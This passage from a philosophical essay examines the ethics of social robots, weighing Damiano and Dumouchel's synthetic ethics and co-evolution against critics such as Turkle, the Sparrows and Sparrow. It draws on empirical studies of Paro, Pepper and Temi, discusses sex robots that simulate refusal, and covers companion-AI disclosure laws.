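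Coeckelbergh is more cautious than Damiano and Dumouchel. He calls his suggestion speculative and advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that seem deceptive by present standards. He also agrees with the Sparrows that using robots to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem. His weakest point is about appearances. A robot can seem like a companion and still be unable to call for help, and its owner may need to know that. The comparison with films also depends on users knowing what they are looking at.

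### What users believe

The early evidence came from a study, published by Peter Kahn and colleagues in 2002, of how enthusiasts wrote about the robot dog Aibo in online forums. Damiano draws on this and other studies in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* when she reports that users see social robots as neither alive nor not alive. This helps Damiano and Dumouchel's case because it suggests that users don't simply mistake robots for animals. But people who join a forum about a robot dog have thought about robots more than most people have, so their views may not be typical.

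In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) surveyed older people living in two retirement villages. They recruited 17 residents and analysed data from 14, aged 61 to 90. Each had eight short sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot that talked about the Seven Wonders of the World. Ten participants had four sessions with a version that showed emotion through its voice, head and arms, and four with a neutral version. The other four participants met only the neutral version.

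The ten rated the robot's social presence higher than the four did, but their ratings of the emotional and neutral versions did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said yes, but all three found it acceptable because they thought the robot would otherwise have been too machine-like. Others said they knew it was a machine.

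These answers count against the idea that older people generally fall for a robot's displays. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately kept the deception mild. Thirteen of the participants had partners and said they weren't lonely, so they were not the people the critics worry about most.

People with dementia are a harder case. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies with 558 participants. Many participants talked to robots as if they were alive, but their beliefs often shifted. One took a robot cat for a machine on some days and a real cat on others. Another told Paro "I love you" and also remarked on its batteries. A third pitied a robot cat for its "two broken legs" and added, "Good job it's not real!"

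Wang and colleagues conclude that talking as if a robot were alive need not show a false belief, since people can knowingly play along, as Dumouchel's jigsaw example would suggest. They think deception becomes a problem when someone responds to a robot's cues automatically and doesn't then correct the first impression. Carers can make this more likely. Thirteen of the studies described how staff talked about the robot during sessions, and in five, staff kept up the illusion that it was alive. The evidence is mostly second-hand, because researchers and carers reported what participants seemed to think.

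In one of the studies, staff treated a robot baby as a real one. When it cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. This exchange went well by the standard of affective coordination, since the robot expressed distress and she responded to it. The person who mentioned Paro's batteries was also coordinating with a robot. The two people differed in what they believed about the robot, and the coordination view has no test for that difference.

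## Co-evolution, synthetic ethics and whether robots isolate people

Damiano and Dumouchel expect people and social robots to change each other as they live together, which they call co-evolution. They borrow the word from biology to describe changes in habits and machines rather than genes. For instance, if a robot never objects to being interrupted, a child might learn that interrupting is fine, and the robot's makers might then design the next model to object.

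In their summary of the book, Damiano and Dumouchel say that every social robot embodies a set of hypotheses about human emotion and social life. Putting one in a home or a hospital is therefore an experiment, and it changes the people involved because the robot can reveal, amplify or redirect some of the ways they deal with one another. They describe this as a circle that is "neither necessarily vicious nor virtuous", so co-evolution may go well or badly. In a later article, *Understanding-by-Building Coexistence*, Damiano (2025) uses the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana's relational idea of social life to explain why robots are becoming part of human coexistence.

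So far, people seem to do most of the adapting. Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Coexist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, observe that today's robots excel at predefined tasks but do poorly in long, changing interactions with people, who adapt all the time. Robots do change from one model to the next, but companies make those changes, partly to sell more robots. The term "co-evolution" can make this sound more like two species adapting to each other than it is.

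### The case against blanket condemnation

Turkle wrote in 2010 that machines of this kind "should not be allowed into the realm of human relationships". In his part of *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Dumouchel replies that this position leaves ethics powerless. Someone who opposes every social robot has no advice for an engineer who wants to make a particular one safer, and he expects engineers to keep building them anyway.

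In 2020 Damiano and Dumouchel also argued that a blanket objection can block projects but never improve them. The projects that need ethical approval typically involve robots meant to work as therapists, trainers or carers. If ethicists offer only such objections, roboticists will write their own guidelines, which Damiano and Dumouchel expect to reflect mostly common prejudices and economic interests.

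This is a fair complaint about Turkle's conclusion, but few of the other critics go that far. The Sharkeys propose only a limited, provisional prohibition, and the Sparrows would have older people vote on each proposed use, which is itself a case-by-case procedure.

Damiano's alternative is synthetic ethics. She thinks ethical problems begin while engineers are designing a robot, so ethicists should be involved from the start. They would watch how people behave with the robot in experiments, then apply what they learn to improve it and judge where it should be used. They would ask, for example, whether it can be a "social connector" that strengthens ties between people, or whether it offers an escape from the effort of dealing with other people. The experiments are also meant to teach us about ourselves by showing how our choices and values change when we interact with robots.

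Damiano and Dumouchel object to judging new machines by a finite list of rules written before the machines existed, though they don't oppose rules as such. They take from Aristotle the idea of prudence, which includes careful attention to what is new, and they want ethicists to discover rules as the need arises.

That approach suits a robot seal better than a weapon, because nobody can try out a killing machine on a population and refine the rules afterwards. The book ends with autonomous weapons, and Leonardo's *Review of Living with Robots* finds synthetic ethics compelling but says the book handles these weapons thinly. Damiano and Dumouchel could answer that weapons are not social robots, but then they need another account of when a general ban is right.

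### Robots for autistic children

The 2018 article compares two projects to show what we miss by judging all social robots alike. The easier one to defend is a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills. A critic might call it deceptive because a child may come to think that it cares, and Dumouchel agrees that someone should raise this concern. Damiano instead says that the robot uses the child's readiness to treat things as partners to help with other parts of social coordination that the child finds hard. An ethical inquiry would then work out what makes the child's relationship with the robot genuine and what precautions it needs, but the article leaves that for later.

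In *Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot* (2018), Brian Scassellati and colleagues looked at whether skills practised with a robot carry over to people. Twelve children spent half an hour a day for a month playing games with a Jibo robot and a caregiver. By the end they were better at sharing attention with an adult, even when the robot was absent. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, such a result could persuade a critic who dislikes the illusion but cares more about whether the child ends up closer to other people.

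### Robots that simulate refusal

The other project is a sex robot with a setting that simulates rape. New Statesman (2017) described one such setting, called "Frigid Farrah" by its makers, as a way to eroticise a woman's lack of consent. Dumouchel argues that critics who call a robot's feelings fake must also call this violence fake, and then have no answer to a user who says that it hurts nobody. He himself objects that such robots encourage rape and make it banal. Damiano goes further in her part of the article, writing that "raping a robot is still rape", because users treat social robots as partners and the act violates an agent.

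Dumouchel is wrong about what the critics can say. Sparrow is one critic who regards robot pets as deceptive, yet in *Robots, rape, and representation* (2017) he condemns the design of these robots because sex with one that refuses represents the rape of a woman. He argues that it may increase the rate of rape, expresses disrespect for women, and shows a serious defect in the user's character. He worries even when designers have better reasons for letting a robot refuse, because some users would probably ignore the refusal. None of these objections requires the robot to be a victim. Sparrow's paper appeared nine months before Dumouchel's argument, and the 2020 article repeats the charge against the critics without citing that paper.

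Other writers also make arguments that don't depend on the robot being a victim. The roboticist Alan Winfield told New Statesman that such a robot represents a woman or girl in a way that invites abuse and deepens the objectification of real women. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, argues for making it a crime to create or use robots designed for these acts, even if the acts harm no person.

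The buyer of such a robot knows what he has bought, so the deception objection doesn't explain what is wrong with it. But people who object to deception can also have other objections to the robot.

Damiano's verdict faces a problem about consent, which, as Winfield points out, a robot can't give. If a robot is the kind of agent whose lack of consent makes sex rape, then sex with a robot that acts willing is also rape, and Damiano's verdict becomes a condemnation of all sex robots. Romy Eskens avoids this in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* by arguing that persons and robots differ in moral status, so the reason non-consensual sex with a person is impermissible doesn't apply to a robot. Damiano could say instead that only the robot's refusal matters. But the refusal is a performance programmed by a company, and the most natural explanation is that it matters because of what it represents and what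 it does to the user, which is close to Sparrow's view.

A better argument in the 2020 article is that people who hear that their dealings with robots are unreal may conclude that what they do to robots has no consequences. Whether abusing a robot makes someone more likely to abuse a person is an empirical question. New Statesman cites research linking violence to the dehumanising of victims, but that is indirect evidence about robots.

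### Who runs the experiment, and for whom

Synthetic ethics takes its name from the synthetic method, in which scientists try to understand something by building it. They build a robot around a hypothesis about how an animal or person produces some behaviour, and if the robot behaves like the living system, the hypothesis becomes more plausible. Bianchini and Datteri say that Damiano and Dumouchel propose a different procedure, which is to put a robot among people and study the people. The robot needn't work like a human, and even a very unrealistic one could be useful for finding out what makes a group's social life break down.

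The 2020 article offers a partial reply by introducing the term "interactive relevance" for artificial systems that can draw natural ones into exchanges worth studying. The term gives the procedure a place in their scheme but doesn't provide a method for carrying it out. I think Bianchini and Datteri's point matters for ethics as well as for philosophy of science.

 If the subjects are people, a study needs what any experiment on people needs, including informed consent and a comparison group.

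Bianchini and Datteri also find the book's treatment of ethics too brief. They say it never explains how the coordination view improves robot ethics. Damiano and Dumouchel concede that the approach "is still in its infancy" and point to a few collaborations between philosophers and engineers.

When John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in 2018, he asked the more political question of who these robots will work for. He feared that a handful of global corporations would define the ethics of companion devices, and that the devices would serve only their creators. He wrote that managing the technology is too important to leave to people who are enthusiastically producing it.

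Damiano and Dumouchel also fear letting companies regulate themselves, which is one reason they want ethicists in the laboratory. But an ethicist who works there depends on the company's goodwill. Synthetic ethics gives her no power to stop a product, publish what she finds or overrule the sales department. This matters most for the kind of robot that worried DeLancey, which makes money by keeping its owner attached.

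### Robots that went away

Dumouchel's case against condemnation relies on the premise that social robots "will not go away", but some have. The company behind Jibo, one of Damiano's three examples, sold its assets in 2018, and the following year the robots told their owners that the servers would soon shut down. In December 2024 Embodied, which made an $800 children's robot called Moxie, said it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie relied on the company's servers, so parents faced explaining to their children why it would stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners keep their robots running.

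These failures show that the industry is less unstoppable than Dumouchel suggests, though they don't refute the premise, since other companies can still build social robots. They also show that losing a robot can be an ethical problem in its own right. In *Toward a Gaian Synthetic Approach*, Damiano and Fleres (2026) propose robots that can dismantle themselves for reuse, a process modeled on programmed cell death. Their concern is ecological, but designers could also plan for the owner's loss.

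Inevitability is also an awkward premise for Dumouchel, because if it is pointless to protest against a technology that is coming anyway, his own objection to sex robots is pointless too.

### What disclosure laws cover

Engineers may ignore the critics, but legislators have listened to some of them. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. New York has required operators of AI companions to remind users of this regularly since November 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, and extra reminders for users the operator knows are minors. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

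These are general rules of the kind Damiano and Dumouchel distrust. They can apply to thousands of products without an ethicist in every laboratory. But California's definition depends on a natural-language interface, so it would cover a robot that talks and keeps up a relationship but not Paro, which only makes animal noises. Disclosure also doesn't help someone who already knows that her companion is a machine and prefers it to her friends.

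### Whether robots bring people together

Turkle predicts that people will make this choice and withdraw from one another, while Damiano and Dumouchel hope that well-designed robots will strengthen human ties. The largest experiment that bears on Turkle's prediction, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), used chatbots. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

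That pattern fits Turkle's prediction, but the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Every group had a chatbot, so the study could not compare users with non-users. A chatbot also has no body, so the results may not apply to a robot that several people can see and touch.

Among studies of robots, the trial that Wendy Moyle and colleagues described in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017) has the strongest design. It involved 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. Nine facilities used Paro, the robotic seal, ten used Paro with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued with usual care. Residents in the first two groups each had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.

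In video recordings, Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, though a standard questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. Paro did better than the disabled seal only at holding residents' attention and getting them to talk. Damiano and Dumouchel distinguish a toy from a robot that responds, and they would expect a responsive partner to engage residents more, but the responses brought no clear additional benefit to mood. The trial can't settle the dispute about human ties, because residents used the seal alone.

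In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Hayley Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a care home in Auckland, New Zealand, to group sessions with the robot seal Paro or to a control group. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the Paro group relative to the controls. More residents joined in conversations about Paro than about the home's dog. This supports the idea that Paro can act as a social connector, but the trial was small, and the group sessions themselves may have caused some of the effect.

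In ordinary use, robots can fall far short of this hope. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) and two colleagues followed Temi, a mobile robot with a screen, during its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona in 2023. The home chose thirty of its healthier residents, all women, to take part. Temi was supposed to chat, announce meals, give the news and liven up music sessions. It kept going wrong, and care workers had to spend time getting it to work. The ethnographer, who visited about two days a week, often had to mediate between the robot and the residents. By the end, Temi spent most of its time switched off at the back of the room.

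Of the two residents who used Temi most, one mainly talked to it, and the other used it to video-call her family. The calls connected her with other people, though a tablet could have done the same. Evidence from one robot in one home can't show what better robots would do.
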